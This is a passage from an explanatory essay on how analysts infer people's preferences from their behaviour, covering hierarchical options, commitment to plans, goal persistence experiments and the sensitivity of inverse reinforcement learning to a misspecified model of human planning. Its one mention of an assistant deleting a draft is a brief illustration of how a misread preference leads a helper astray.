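In hierarchical planning, an option has three parts: the states in which the agent can start it, a policy for choosing actions, and the probability of stopping in each state. The woman can start "go to the office cash machine" anywhere in town. Her policy is to follow the streets she knows, and the probability of stopping is 0 until she reaches the machine, where it is 1. An ordinary action is an option that always stops after one step.

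Chris Cundy and Daniel Filan build a model of human planning from these parts in *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which is also the source of the example of the taxi and the friend's bicycle. In their model, a person has a limited set of options, chooses between them with the Boltzmann formula, and follows the chosen option until it stops. She may choose carelessly between options but carry each one out reliably, as people do with well-practised skills.

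An option can have a goal that matters only while the option lasts. *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (2026), which is about specifying rewards for AI agents, uses one reward function for actions within an option and another for choosing between options. On her way to get cash, the woman treats each step towards the office as progress, but being near the office is worth nothing to her once she has the cash. An analyst who uses a single reward function for both levels may mistake the subgoal for something she wants for its own sake.

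### The driver who goes by way of work

Cundy and Filan illustrate their method with a simulated taxi driver on a grid of 25 squares. Each move costs the driver 1, and delivering a passenger earns 20. He knows the way to his workplace, which is one square east of a landmark called B. When a passenger wants to go to B, the driver finds it easier to drive to work and then go one square west. The analyst knows the costs and the fare, and knows that up to five squares may be free to enter, perhaps because the driver enjoys driving there.

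Suppose he starts three squares south of B. He could reach B in three moves, but he makes four moves to his workplace and then one back to B. The analyst sees only the moves, so must first list every sequence of options that could have produced them. He may have chosen "go to work" at the start, or made one, two or three single moves before choosing it. He may also have chosen all five moves separately.

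The analyst then works out how probable each sequence is under each possible reward function. Suppose that if the person doesn't enjoy the roads to work, he chooses "go to work" with probability 0.3 at each square on the way, and the single move toward work with probability 0.1. If he does enjoy them, the probabilities are 0.4 and 0.3. Once he is at work, he moves west with probability 0.8 in both cases.

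| How he produced the drive | Doesn't enjoy the roads | Enjoys the roads |
|---|---|---|
| "Go to work", then one move | 0.2400 | 0.3200 |
| One move, "go to work", one move | 0.0240 | 0.0960 |
| Two moves, "go to work", one move | 0.0024 | 0.0288 |
| Three moves, "go to work", one move | 0.0002 | 0.0086 |
| Five separate moves | 0.0001 | 0.0065 |
| Total | 0.267 | 0.460 |

The drive is about 1.7 times as probable if he enjoys the roads as it is if he doesn't. If the analyst initially gave a 10% chance that he enjoys them, Bayes' rule raises that chance to 16%.

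An analyst who leaves out the option "go to work" would instead conclude that the driver probably enjoys the roads. If the values of the other choices stay the same, removing that option raises the probability of each move to 0.1 ÷ 0.7 = 0.14 if he doesn't enjoy the roads and 0.3 ÷ 0.6 = 0.5 if he does. The drive takes four of these moves in a row, so it is now 150 times as probable if he enjoys the roads as if he doesn't, and the probability that he enjoys them rises from 10% to 94%.

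More data may not correct this. If he doesn't enjoy the roads, he will take this route on 27% of drives, but the model without options predicts it on only 0.03%. Even if he usually drives straight to B, a few trips past his workplace will convince the analyst that he enjoys the roads. In Cundy and Filan's simulation, standard Bayesian IRL assigned less probability to the true reward function as the number of drives grew, while the hierarchical method continued to assign it high probability.

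Cundy and Filan also tested their method without telling the analyst the driver's options. They allowed any set of up to three options, each leading to one of 16 squares near the landmarks, which gives 697 possible sets. Their algorithm moved at random between combinations of rewards and options, spending more time on the more probable ones. After five drives, it gave the true reward function a probability of 0.55, compared with less than 0.03 for the standard method. The test favoured their method, because the simulated driver planned exactly as the method assumed and the analyst knew his β.

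### Finding a route through Wikipedia

Cundy and Filan also tested their method on real people whose goals were known. In the online game Wikispeedia, players start at one Wikipedia article and try to reach another by clicking as few links as possible. Cundy and Filan modelled players as having options for reaching the most visited articles, such as "United States", "Europe" and "Earth". The model fitted best with about 150 of these options. They find this number reasonable, since a typical player may know one or two hundred topics well enough to navigate to them expertly.

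The task was to use the first few clicks of a game to distinguish the player's target from a random article equally far from the current page. Guessing would be right half the time. The model without options was right 62% of the time on average, and adding the options raised this to 66%. An earlier method based on the similarity of the articles' texts did about as well, and one with more hand-crafted features did better.

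The improvement is modest, and it doesn't show that players treat a route to "United States" as one unit. A player who chose each link separately but favoured familiar titles would also pass through that article often. The evidence would be stronger if the model could predict where players stop to think, since players who treat the route as one unit should pause after reaching a familiar article but not on the way to it.

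### Too many possible plans

The five-move drive had five possible explanations. If the driver makes ten such drives in a day, there are 5¹⁰ combinations of explanations, or almost 10 million. There are even more possibilities if the analyst doesn't know which options the driver has. Even if each option is just a rule that gives one of four moves for each of 25 squares, there are 4²⁵ possible rules, about a quadrillion, and the driver could have any combination of them. The analyst could discard unlikely sequences early on, but Cundy and Filan warn that this might discard the right one if the model of the driver is wrong.

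When the options are known, the analyst can keep a running total for each option and update it after every move, instead of listing the sequences. This works because the driver's next move depends only on where he is and which option he is following. Ten drives then take about ten times as much work as one. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the active option as a hidden variable, with "no option" as one of its values, and looks for the options that make the recorded behaviour most probable. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, describes approximate methods that learn a set of skills while learning to guess which skill was active and where each one began and ended.

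These methods identify what an agent can do, but not what it wants. To infer what it wants as well, the analyst has to recalculate the value of every option for every reward function under consideration, which took up most of the computing time in the Wikispeedia test. The analyst could reduce this work by first learning a person's options from behaviour whose purpose is obvious, and then keeping them fixed. For example, the analyst could learn from the driver's weekday commute that he knows the way to work, and use this to interpret his drives with passengers.

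Other recent work avoids parts of the problem. *SPLASH!* (2025) learns rewards from imperfect hierarchical demonstrations. It ranks the demonstrations and looks for a reward function that gives better ones a higher total. The analyst doesn't have to explain each move, but the ranking has to be right. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* represents goals as short programs and allows for limited planning both in choosing the steps of a task and in carrying out the physical movements.

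### Subgoals that belong to the task

A detour can be part of the task. Nakahashi, Baker and Tenenbaum (2016), in *Modeling Human Understanding of Complex Intentional Action*, describe a warehouse where workers are rewarded for reaching a destination only if they have collected everything on their list along the way. Each job has one or more possible lists. Workers may also pick up other items, but only if this doesn't make their route longer.

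A worker who goes out of her way to collect item 5 probably needs it. If item 5 is on one of the shortest routes, a single trip past it is very weak evidence that she needs it, but repeated trips can still be informative. Suppose a worker who didn't need item 5 would walk past it by chance on a third of her trips. The chance of her walking past it on eight trips in a row would be (1/3)⁸, or about 1 in 6,600.

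The model assumes that workers plan each stretch of the route nearly perfectly, and favours explanations with few different lists. Nakahashi and colleagues showed 29 adults eight routes for each of 22 jobs and asked them which lists the job had. The model's answers correlated with theirs at 0.973. The correlation was 0.644 for a version that analysed each route separately and so couldn't use repetition across routes, 0.495 for a rule that assumed workers needed everything they picked up, and 0.267 for one that counted how many routes included each possible list.

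These results show how people interpret others' plans, but provide little evidence about how people make their own. Nakahashi and colleagues also tested whether the model could help a worker by fetching one of the remaining items. With only a few earlier routes to learn from, the helper did almost as well as one that knew the lists, but both the workers and the helper were simulated.

The warehouse worker and the taxi driver both make detours, but for different reasons. The worker would reject a shorter route that missed item 5, because she would fail the job. The driver would welcome the direct route to B, unless he enjoys the roads to work. The analyst can tell these cases apart by offering a shorter route, or by looking at what happens when the subgoal is no longer needed. If somebody else has already collected item 5, the worker should stop making the detour. If the driver's workplace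 moves, his route should also change, at least once he has learned the way to the new one, even though his passengers' destinations are the same.

Robotics researchers often give every subgoal its own reward. *Hierarchical Task Decomposition for Execution Monitoring and Error Recovery* (2025) describes a method that splits a demonstration into segments, each with a simple reward for reaching its subgoal. In *HIRL*, Krishnan, Garg and colleagues (2016) do something similar, but also record which subgoals the robot has reached, so that it has to reach them in the right order. In a simulated parking task, their rewards let a learner reach 80% success in 32% fewer time steps than rewards from a standard IRL method.

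Krishnan and colleagues designed these rewards to make learning faster, so they needn't match what the demonstrator wants. In their example, a surgeon ultimately cares about the scar, but it is easier to teach a robot to complete each stitch. An analyst who concluded that the surgeon valued stitches for their own sake would think the surgeon wanted as many as possible.

### Why people stick to plans

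A plan can also stop someone from considering alternatives that appear after she has made it. The philosopher Michael Bratman argues this is one of the main uses of plans. In *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) proposed a design for an artificial agent whose plans limit how much further reasoning it has to do. Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, gives the example of someone who has planned a weekend's meals, and who looks for the ingredients and ignores the music shops. An analyst who saw her walk past a music shop couldn't conclude that she dislikes music.

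Such a person also needs a way to notice when her plan should change. Cariani imagines someone who has bought train tickets and booked a hotel for a trip to New York to see a Broadway musical. Then one of her favourite artists announces a concert near her home in Washington. By default, her plan rules out the concert, but the news may make her reconsider. She may still decide to go to New York, so reconsidering a plan is different from changing it.

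An observer can't tell from her trip to New York whether she reconsidered it. If she thought about the concert and still went, she preferred the trip, at least with the tickets already paid for. If she never thought about the concert, her trip shows only what she preferred when she booked. Asking her whether she considered the concert would be more informative than watching her board the train.

Checking whether to reconsider saves effort only if the check takes less effort than reconsidering, so it will sometimes miss a better option. Cariani proposes reconsidering whenever an alternative is good enough in some respect that takes almost no effort to judge. Suppose that reconsidering takes the woman 1 unit of effort, and that 5% of the alternatives she comes across are better than her plan, by 10 units on average. Considering all of them would gain her 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 units each on average,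 which is less than the effort it takes. But if 40% of the alternatives involving a favourite artist are better by the same amount, she would gain 4 units from each of those she considers.

A person who follows this rule will sometimes miss something she would have preferred. Bratman therefore distinguishes whether a habit of reconsidering serves someone well over time from whether she acts reasonably by following it on a particular day. She can act reasonably even when she would have done better to change her mind. *Strategies, scheduling effects, and the stability of intentions*, a 1992 reply to Bratman, suggests that some of this persistence needs no special habit. It argues that thinking takes time, so anyone has to put off some questions while dealing with others. If that is why the woman hasn't reconsidered her taxis, she might change her mind once she has a quiet morning to think.

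### Persisting after a better goal appears

Experiments suggest that people stick to goals even when switching would be better. Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Intention beyond desire*, asked people to steer a figure to either of two equally desirable restaurants in as few steps as possible. Sometimes the figure unexpectedly drifted off course, making the other restaurant the better choice. An agent that only maximised reward would have switched, but people tended to keep heading for the first restaurant. They also avoided paths that kept both restaurants available for longer. An analyst who saw only the steps after the drift might conclude that they preferred the first restaurant.

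This tendency may develop in childhood. *The development of commitment* studied 50 children aged 5 and 6, and suggests that only the 6-year-olds committed to partly finished plans.

People in Cheng and colleagues' task had little time to invest in a goal. In *Goal commitment is supported by vmPFC through selective attention*, Holton, Grohn and colleagues (2024) asked 30 people to fill fishing nets with octopus, crab or fish. A net could hold only one kind, so switching meant emptying it, and people earned a reward only for full nets. Suppose a net holds 100 units and already contains 60 of octopus. If each turn yields 10 units of octopus or 50 of crab, filling the net with octopus takes four more turns, while switching to crab takes only two.

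Participants stayed with their current catch more often than a near-optimal model did. As the net filled, this bias grew and they became less sensitive to changes in the offers, especially offers of other seafood. For someone catching octopus, a good offer of crab therefore lost its influence faster than a bad offer of octopus did. To learn how someone ranks two goals, an analyst should offer the choice before that person has made much progress towards either.

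Holton and colleagues think people's attention narrows to the goal they are pursuing. Between turns in a second session, they briefly showed participants pictures of all three kinds of seafood and asked where each had been. Participants located the kind they were collecting faster and more accurately, even though doing so had no effect on the offers. Those with a larger advantage for that kind also tended to persist more (a correlation of 0.50). This test is useful because it measures attention separately from choices, and it suggests that people may persist because they are paying less attention to the alternatives.

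In a separate group of 23 patients with brain injuries, those with damage to one area at the front of the brain persisted less. They also filled their nets faster than the other patients and about as fast as healthy people of the same age. Only four or five patients had this damage, depending on how the researchers defined the area, so this result needs repeating.

Emptying the net may have discouraged people from switching, as the sunk-cost effect would predict. *Building momentum* (Aenugu and O'Doherty, 2025) removed that penalty. Participants collected tokens of three kinds and earned points for each complete set of seven. They could switch kinds at any time and keep their tokens. One kind was easier to get than the others, and the easy kind changed every 30 rounds. The best strategy was to switch to the new easy kind, but participants more often worked on whichever set was closest to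 complete.

Some of these choices were sensible for someone who wanted a reward soon. If a set needs one more token and each try has a 20% chance of success, finishing it takes five rounds on average. Completing a new set at 80% would take almost nine. Aenugu and O'Doherty allowed for this by comparing participants with an agent that pursued the set with the shortest expected completion time. Participants still favoured the nearly complete set when the agent chose a different one. They did so less when the researchers told them how much the chances differed, which suggests that some of the persistence came from underestimating the alternatives.

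The model that fitted best values a goal by its "momentum":

momentum = share of the goal completed × current rate of progress

Suppose a participant has 5 of 7 tokens of one kind, with a 20% chance of getting another each round, and 1 of 7 of a second kind, with an 80% chance. The first set has a momentum of 5/7 × 0.2 = 0.14 and the second 1/7 × 0.8 = 0.11, so she continues with the first, even though it will take ten more rounds on average and the second only 7.5. When Aenugu and O'Doherty used sets of different sizes, momentum still predicted people's choices better than the distance to completion did.

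People may have enjoyed completing sets, which could produce the same good fit without any mistake on their part. In that case, the analysis has left out a motive. To test this, an experimenter could offer to have a computer finish the set, with no penalty to the participant. Someone who only wanted to see the set complete should accept and move on to the easier tokens, while someone who enjoyed finishing it herself might refuse.

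### When persistence saves thought

Following momentum takes less thought than predicting how long each goal will take. In Aenugu and O'Doherty's simulations, it worked almost as well when the chances of getting each kind of token changed gradually, because a goal that had been going well usually continued to. It did worse when the chances suddenly reversed, as they did in the experiment. An experiment full of sudden reversals may therefore make people look less sensible than they are in daily life.

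Holton and colleagues make a similar point about attention. Ignoring alternatives hurt people in the fishing game, but outside the laboratory it can spare them the effort of switching back and forth and let them concentrate on what they are doing. To judge whether someone should have reconsidered, the analyst needs to know how much effort it would have taken, how likely it was to change that person's choice, and how much the person would have gained.

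How often the choice comes up also matters. In the first version of the taxi example, the woman would gain 1.4 units each time she cycled. If rethinking how she travels takes 10 units of effort, it isn't worth doing for one Tuesday. But if she only has to rethink it once, a year of cycling every Tuesday would gain her about 73 units. It is therefore reasonable for her to take a taxi without thinking about it on any particular Tuesday, but a mistake to go the whole year without reconsidering.

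## Comparing the models and catching a wrong one

An analyst could explain the woman's taxis by habit, a short planning horizon, a false belief about her friend, a missing motive or a plan she made years ago. The model that predicts her behaviour best may still be wrong about what she wants. In Kim, Jeong and colleagues' road tasks, the best predictor was direct imitation, which doesn't represent wants.

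An analyst who knows that someone is biased can still infer the wrong preferences by assuming the wrong bias. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, loses sleep working on it and still misses the deadline. The student underestimated the work. An analyst who blames hyperbolic discounting instead might conclude that the student enjoys writing late at night. A computer assistant acting on this conclusion might delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

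### Recovering known rewards

Before fitting a model to a real person's choices, the analyst can test it on simulated ones. The analyst picks a reward function, uses the model to generate as many choices as the real record contains, and fits the model to them. If the inferred rewards are far from the ones the analyst picked, fitting the model to the real record won't recover the person's rewards either, even if the model describes her perfectly.

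Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) explain in *Human irrationality* that this step needs simulations because researchers can't choose a volunteer's biases or look up the volunteer's true rewards. They could ask the volunteer about the rewards, but they would have to make assumptions about how biases affect the answers.

Recovery can fail because two settings of a model have nearly the same effect. In a common model of learning, each reward changes the value of the chosen option to

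(1 − learning rate) × old value + learning rate × sensitivity to reward

If the old value is 0, one reward raises it to 1 with either a learning rate of 0.2 and a sensitivity of 5 or a learning rate of 0.5 and a sensitivity of 2. The values differ only later, for example after a second reward in a row, when they are 1.8 and 1.5. A short record may therefore make the product of the two settings much easier to estimate than either one alone.

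The fitting method can also be at fault. Zhu, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Reinforcement Learning Model to Behavioral Data under Bandits*, show that finding the best fit for such models can take exponentially long in the worst case. They propose solving an easier problem, which requires only that older rewards count for no more than newer ones. In their tests, this performed about as well as the best existing methods and took much less time. When a fit to simulated choices recovers the wrong settings, the analyst can check whether the true settings fit better. If they do, the search failed; otherwise, the record contains too little information.

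### Telling rival models apart

The analyst then generates choices from each rival model, fits all the models to them, and counts how often the comparison selects the model that generated them. For example, two of the earlier explanations were that the woman prefers the bicycle by 1 unit but has a strong taxi habit, and that she prefers the taxi by 1 unit. Both predict taxis on 95% of ordinary Tuesdays, but when she has plenty of time to think, the first predicts 72% and the second 99%. The table shows how often an analyst would choose the wrong explanation by picking whichever makes the record more probable.

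| Record | Wrong if she prefers the bicycle | Wrong if she prefers the taxi |
|---|---|---|
| 5 Tuesdays with plenty of time | 19% | 5% |
| 20 Tuesdays with plenty of time | 1% | 2% |

These figures are for an analyst who knows both predictions exactly. Errors will be more common if the analyst also has to estimate her habit and how much the extra time helps.

The winning model may still be wrong if the true explanation isn't among the rivals. To catch this, the analyst can check whether the model would produce other features of the record. Suppose the woman cycled on 5 Tuesdays out of 100, and all five were consecutive. If each Tuesday were independent, the chance of all five trips falling in a row would be about 1 in 780,000. Both explanations predict the right number of taxis, but neither explains the run. Perhaps her car-owning neighbour was ill that month, or her motives changed for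 a while.

### Predicting choices left out of the fit

A flexible model can fit chance patterns in the recorded choices, so the analyst should compare models on choices left out of the fitting. If there are too few choices to leave any out, the analyst can penalise each model for its fitted parameters instead. Two common penalised scores start from −2 times the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the recorded choices. For each fitted parameter, the Akaike information criterion (AIC) adds 2, and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) adds the logarithm of the number of choices. Under either criterion, the analyst prefers the model with the lowest score.

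AIC and BIC can disagree. Suppose a fixed-reward model with one fitted number gives 100 choices a log-probability of −60, and a switching model with three fitted numbers gives them −57.5. The AIC totals are 122 and 121, which favours switching, but the BIC totals are 124.6 and 128.8, which favours a fixed reward. The analyst can test both criteria on simulated records of the same length to find out which to trust.

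The number of fitted parameters is only a rough measure of a model's flexibility, so it often helps to check how well the model fits random choices, as Si did with choice shares.

*Toward Global Intent Inference for Human Motion by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Mehrdad, Sabbah and colleagues, 2026) uses a very flexible model of how 15 people reached for a bar. The model assumes that people minimise a weighted sum of seven costs, such as energy and joint acceleration, and lets the weights change roughly every two recorded time points. With separate weights for each person and starting posture, the predicted joint angles were off by 9.6 degrees on average, compared with 15.4 for an earlier model with fixed weights. A model with that many weights could fit better even if people's aims never changed. With a single set of changing weights for all 15 people and all five starting postures, the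 error was still only about 12.5 degrees. This result is more informative, and suggests that some of the pattern is common to everyone.

Even so, the earlier model used a different fitting method, which may explain part of the improvement. The changing weights could also be making up for a cost missing from the list of seven, so they don't show that people want different things from moment to moment.

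### Testing the rewards in a new environment

Tuesdays left out of the fitting resemble the ones used in it, so a model can predict them well and still have the wrong rewards. Suppose the taxi is worth 3 to the woman, cycling is worth −1, and the £15 she saves by cycling buys a dinner worth 3 one step later. Her discount factor is 0.9, so the bicycle's value is −1 + 0.9 × 3 = 1.7. An analyst who knows β and the rewards for the taxi and for cycling can work out the 1.7 from how often she cycles. But an analyst who wrongly assumes a discount factor of 0.5 will infer that the dinner is worth 5.4, because −1 + 0.5 × 5.4 is also 1.7.

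Both accounts predict ordinary Tuesdays equally well. Now suppose the friend sells her the same dinner for £15 when she collects the bicycle, so she doesn't have to wait for it. Cycling is then worth −1 + 3 = 2, so she should still usually take the taxi. Under the analyst's rewards, cycling is worth 4.4, so the analyst predicts that she will usually cycle.

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that this risk remains even when a standard model describes the person correctly. The inferred rewards still aren't guaranteed to pick out the best behaviour if the discount factor or the consequences of actions change. The only safe change is to where she starts. Success in one new environment is therefore good evidence about similar changes but not about every change.

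A related problem arises when the helper plans further ahead than the person. The two-step planner takes path A whatever the prize on path B is worth, so you can't tell from her choice whether the prize is worth more than 5 to her, even if you know exactly how she plans. A helper who looks three steps ahead needs to know this, because it should recommend B only if the prize is worth more than 5. In their work on non-exponential discounting, Skalse and Abate also prove that if the person and the helper discount differently at any delay that can occur, this problem arises in some environment.

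### Which errors about the planner are harmless

An analyst will never have a perfect model of a person, so it is useful to know which errors don't matter. Skalse and Abate work this out for an analyst with unlimited data, using two standards. The inferred rewards meet the weaker standard if they identify the best behaviour, and the stricter one if they rank all possible policies correctly.

The Boltzmann model meets the weaker standard if, in every state, the person chooses the best action more often than any other, no matter which mistakes she makes most often. Suppose the bicycle is worth 2 to her, the bus 1 and the taxi 0, and she chooses them 50%, 20% and 30% of the time. An analyst using the Boltzmann formula will correctly conclude that she likes the bicycle best. But the analyst will also wrongly conclude that she prefers the taxi to the bus, and will send her a taxi when the bicycle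 is unavailable.

The stricter standard rules out nearly every error. The Boltzmann model meets it only if the person is Boltzmann-rational and the analyst's only mistake, if any, is the value of β. A model that assumes perfect choice allows no error under either standard. An analyst using it has to treat every option the person ever takes as equally good, so after one absent-minded bus trip the analyst must rate the bus as highly as the bicycle.

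The Boltzmann model fails even the weaker standard when a woman prefers the bicycle but takes a taxi on 19 Tuesdays out of 20.

### How large the error can be

Under Skalse and Abate's two standards, a slightly wrong reward function counts the same as a badly wrong one. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) instead measures how far the inferred rewards are from the true ones.

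Hong and colleagues first show that a tiny error in the model of the planner can cause a huge error in the inferred rewards. Suppose a woman can leave home at any moment between 8:00 and 9:00. She leaves at 8:50, and the analyst infers that she likes to leave late. She might actually like leaving at 8:00 but have a tendency, shared only by people who like 8:00, to leave at exactly 8:50. If the tendency affects a short enough stretch of time around 8:50, her overall pattern hardly differs from the analyst's model, yet the analyst has her preference almost backwards. Hong and colleagues think such cases are unlikely in practice, because someone would have to design the tendency around the actions the analyst observed.

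They then prove a more hopeful result. On average over possible records,

squared error in the rewards ≤ (2 ÷ c) × difference between the true and assumed policies

Here KL divergence measures the difference between policies, and c measures how quickly the fit gets worse as the rewards move away from their best values. The result requires c to be above zero, which roughly means that raising an option's reward never makes the person less likely to choose it. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation task where this condition fails.

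The guarantee can be weak even when it applies. For example, in a single Boltzmann choice between two options with β at 1, c can be at most about 0.05 if the possible rewards include a case where she picks the same option 95% of the time. The squared error could then be more than 40 times the difference between the policies.

In their experiments with three simulated mazes, the analyst inferred the value of a distant goal from the behaviour of people who underestimated the risk of slipping or discounted the future too much. In all three, small errors in the analyst's model of the planner led to small errors in the goal's inferred value. The researchers also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad, and trained a program to imitate them. The players often misjudged gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways. As the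 researchers moved the assumed planner from a near-perfect pilot towards the imitation, the inferred position of the pad became steadily more accurate.

These tasks were easier than inferring a person's preferences because each had only one unknown number. In the Lunar Lander test, the assumed planner also moved closer to the program that had generated the data. This result shows that a more accurate model of the planner would help, but not that an analyst could find one.

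Skalse and Abate are more pessimistic in a later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), which concludes that very mild errors about the planner can lead to very large errors about the rewards. They object to measuring error by squared distance because it doesn't track how rewards rank the options. By that measure, rewards of 1 and 0 for two options are far from rewards of 100 and 0, which rank the options the same way, while rewards of 0.01 and 0 are very close to rewards of 0 and 0.01, which rank them in the opposite order. Their own measure ignores scale and is zero only when two reward functions rank all policies alike.

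The choice of measure explains some of the disagreement. Suppose the woman prefers the bicycle by 0.02 units and so cycles 50.5% of the time. If a slight bias lowers this to 49.5%, the analyst will infer that she prefers the taxi by 0.02. The squared error is only 0.0016, but on Skalse and Abate's measure the error is as large as possible. If a helper booked her one taxi on this basis, she would be only slightly worse off. The analyst should therefore check both whether the ranking is right and how much the person would lose from a mistake.

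More recently, Kim and colleagues found another weakness in standard methods. They constructed records on which two common methods keep an error of at least a fixed size, even when a mix of the observed people comes arbitrarily close to perfect behaviour. One method uses the Boltzmann approach with a separate β for each person, and the other ranks people by skill. Their own method assumes a limit on how far each person falls short of the best behaviour, instead of modelling the errors. If the limits are right, it closes in on suitable rewards in these cases. The records were specially designed, so they don't show how often the problem arises.

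### When mistakes reveal more than good choices

Irrational behaviour can be more informative than perfect behaviour if the analyst models it correctly. Someone who always makes the best choice takes the bicycle whether she prefers it by 1 unit or by 5. A Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 takes it 73% of the time in the first case and over 99% in the second, so how often she errs shows how strong her preference is.

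Chan and colleagues tested this on 20 small random environments, each with ten states and two actions. There were 64 possible reward functions, and the analyst knew exactly how each simulated person planned. They tried eight kinds of irrationality at various strengths, including optimism, hyperbolic discounting and short planning horizons. With 30 observed actions, seven of the eight had at least one strength at which the analyst learned more than from a perfect planner. The exception was a bias in how people perceive gains and losses. Many other strengths made the rewards harder to infer, so the result shows only that mistakes can help.

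In a driving simulation, a driver has to join a lane between two cars. The analyst considers four equally likely reward functions, which differ in how much the driver values speed. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges in much the same way under all four. Drivers who plan only three or five steps ahead go off the road to overtake if they value speed enough, and otherwise merge.

| Steps planned ahead | Typical probability given to the true rewards | Similarity of inferred and true rewards (1 is best) |
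|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 0.999 |
| 5 | 44% | 0.940 |
| 7 | 25% | 0.350 |

The analyst starts at 25%, so they learn almost nothing from watching the best planner. The last column comes from a separate method that produces a single estimate of the rewards.

This advantage disappears if the analyst has the wrong model. In Chan and colleagues' work, an analyst who treated the biased people as Boltzmann-rational could end up giving the true rewards a lower probability than before seeing any behaviour. The same thing happened with Cundy and Filan's taxi driver, where leaving out "go to work" cut the probability of the truth from 90% to 6%.

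An approximate model was often enough to avoid this. In many cases, a model with the right kind of bias at the wrong strength still gave better results than the Boltzmann model. Chan and colleagues also simulated people who discounted too steeply and fitted them with a model of people who stop planning after a fixed number of steps, then did the reverse. Both models were wrong, but they still represented short-sightedness and did better than the Boltzmann model. Identifying the kind of bias therefore seems more important than measuring its strength precisely, at least for simulated people with one bias each.

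### Learning biases from data

An analyst could try to learn the planner itself instead of choosing a bias. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that this is impossible without further assumptions, so Shah and colleagues assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. They also had to assume either that the analyst knows the rewards in some of the tasks or that the person is close to optimal.

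Their planner was a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and produces a policy. When they knew the rewards for some tasks, they trained the network on those, then kept it fixed and searched for the rewards that best explained behaviour in the others. When they knew none of the rewards, they pushed the network towards optimal planning and used it to infer them. The simulated people moved around a grid and had biases. Some gave in to nearby rewards, some planned detours to avoid temptation, some misjudged the chance of slipping, and some looked only a few steps ahead.

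Learning the planner could give better reward estimates than assuming the wrong bias. But the network planned less accurately than an exact calculation, and the resulting loss outweighed the benefit of learning the bias. Shah and colleagues recommend combining data with what researchers already know about human biases.

Chan and colleagues later avoided the network's errors by giving the analyst an exact model of each bias, and found that the right model made a very large difference. Together, the two studies suggest that the potential gain is large but that the 2019 method could not achieve it. Shah and colleagues expected their approach to improve with better networks, but it would still need their assumptions.

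### Interventions that separate the explanations

An experimenter can often learn more by changing one thing about the situation than by collecting more of the same choices. The table lists four such changes. The evidence for them is uneven, and only the second row describes a direct test.

| Change | Explanation it tests | What should happen if the explanation is right | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
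| Give more time to decide | Limited planning | The person chooses options with better long-term results | Kim, Jeong and colleagues cite experiments in which time pressure made people plan less deeply, but have not yet tested their own model this way |
| Correct the person's information | False belief | The choice changes once the person believes the new information | Aenugu and O'Doherty told people how much the chances of success differed, and they stuck less to nearly complete sets |
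| Satisfy a need beforehand | Changing motives | The person stops seeking what would meet that need | Ke and colleagues' mice tended to stop seeking water after visiting the port, but nobody controlled when they drank |
| Block a subgoal | Nested goals | The person looks for another way to the subgoal, even if a better plan is available | Cheng and colleagues pushed people off course instead, and they tended to keep heading for their first restaurant |

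An intervention can change more than the experimenter intends. Telling the woman that her friend is at home on Tuesdays corrects a false belief, but it also reminds her of the bicycle. The experimenter could therefore mention the bicycle on some Tuesdays without saying where the friend is. If she starts cycling after the reminder alone, she had probably overlooked the bicycle. If she cycles only when she hears that the friend is at home, she probably had the wrong belief.

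Blocking a subgoal has a similar difficulty. Suppose the cash machine outside the shopper's office closes for a month, and she finds the one in the market. If she goes back to the office machine when it reopens, she may like being near the office, or she may have returned to her old plan. Asking her to compare the two routes before the office machine reopens would help separate these explanations.

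Simulating an intervention before trying it on anyone is worthwhile, because the experiment can't separate rival models that predict the same response. A lack of response can also be ambiguous, since a person given an extra hour to decide may spend it on something else.

### Response times and stated reasons

How long someone takes to choose can provide evidence that the choice itself does not. If people take longer when two options are close in value, a quick choice suggests a strong preference. But the woman would also be quick if she phoned for a taxi out of habit, without comparing it with anything. Raising the fare gradually from £15 would help to distinguish the two explanations. She should slow down as the taxi gets closer in value to the bicycle if she is comparing them, but stay just as quick if she is following a habit, at least until the fare is high enough to make her stop and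 think.

Speed can also be a measure of attention, as it was in Holton and colleagues' fishing game.

People's own explanations are also useful, but they need the same testing as any other model. The participant Tversky interviewed could report how he chose, but not the consequences of choosing that way. If the woman says she takes taxis because cycling is dangerous, the analyst can check whether she cycles once there is a safer route.

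Asking before the choice is usually better than asking after it. The student with the late paper might later say working under pressure suits them, which would make the missed deadline look like a preference. If the student had written down "two weeks" on the first day, the note would show that they had expected to finish on time.

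## Deciding which inferred motives count as the person's preferences

A model can pass all these tests and still leave a helper unsure what to do. Suppose a man has smoked for twenty years. If a friend asks him at breakfast whether he would like a cigarette or a stick of gum at noon, he picks the gum because he wants to have quit, but if the friend asks at noon, he picks the cigarette. People who quit years ago tell him that both desires fade, so he may eventually want neither the cigarette nor the satisfaction of having quit.

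Even if the analyst has correctly measured the smoker's craving and his wish to quit, the friend still has to decide at noon whether to lend him a lighter. To decide, the friend needs a reason to count one of those wants, rather than the other, as the smoker's preference. Watching him for longer won't provide that reason, because his behaviour is no longer in doubt.

### Choices that no other choice contradicts

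Economists traditionally treat whatever a person chooses as better for that person, but this gives no answer when the person's choices conflict. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, keep as much of this approach as they can. They count one option as better for a person than another only if he *unambiguously chooses* it, meaning that he never takes the other option when this one is available.

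The smoker always takes a £12 packet over an identical one at £14, so the cheaper packet is better for him. His choice between gum and a cigarette depends on when the friend asks, so neither is better for him. On this view, the friend has no grounds for either withholding the lighter or urging him to take it.

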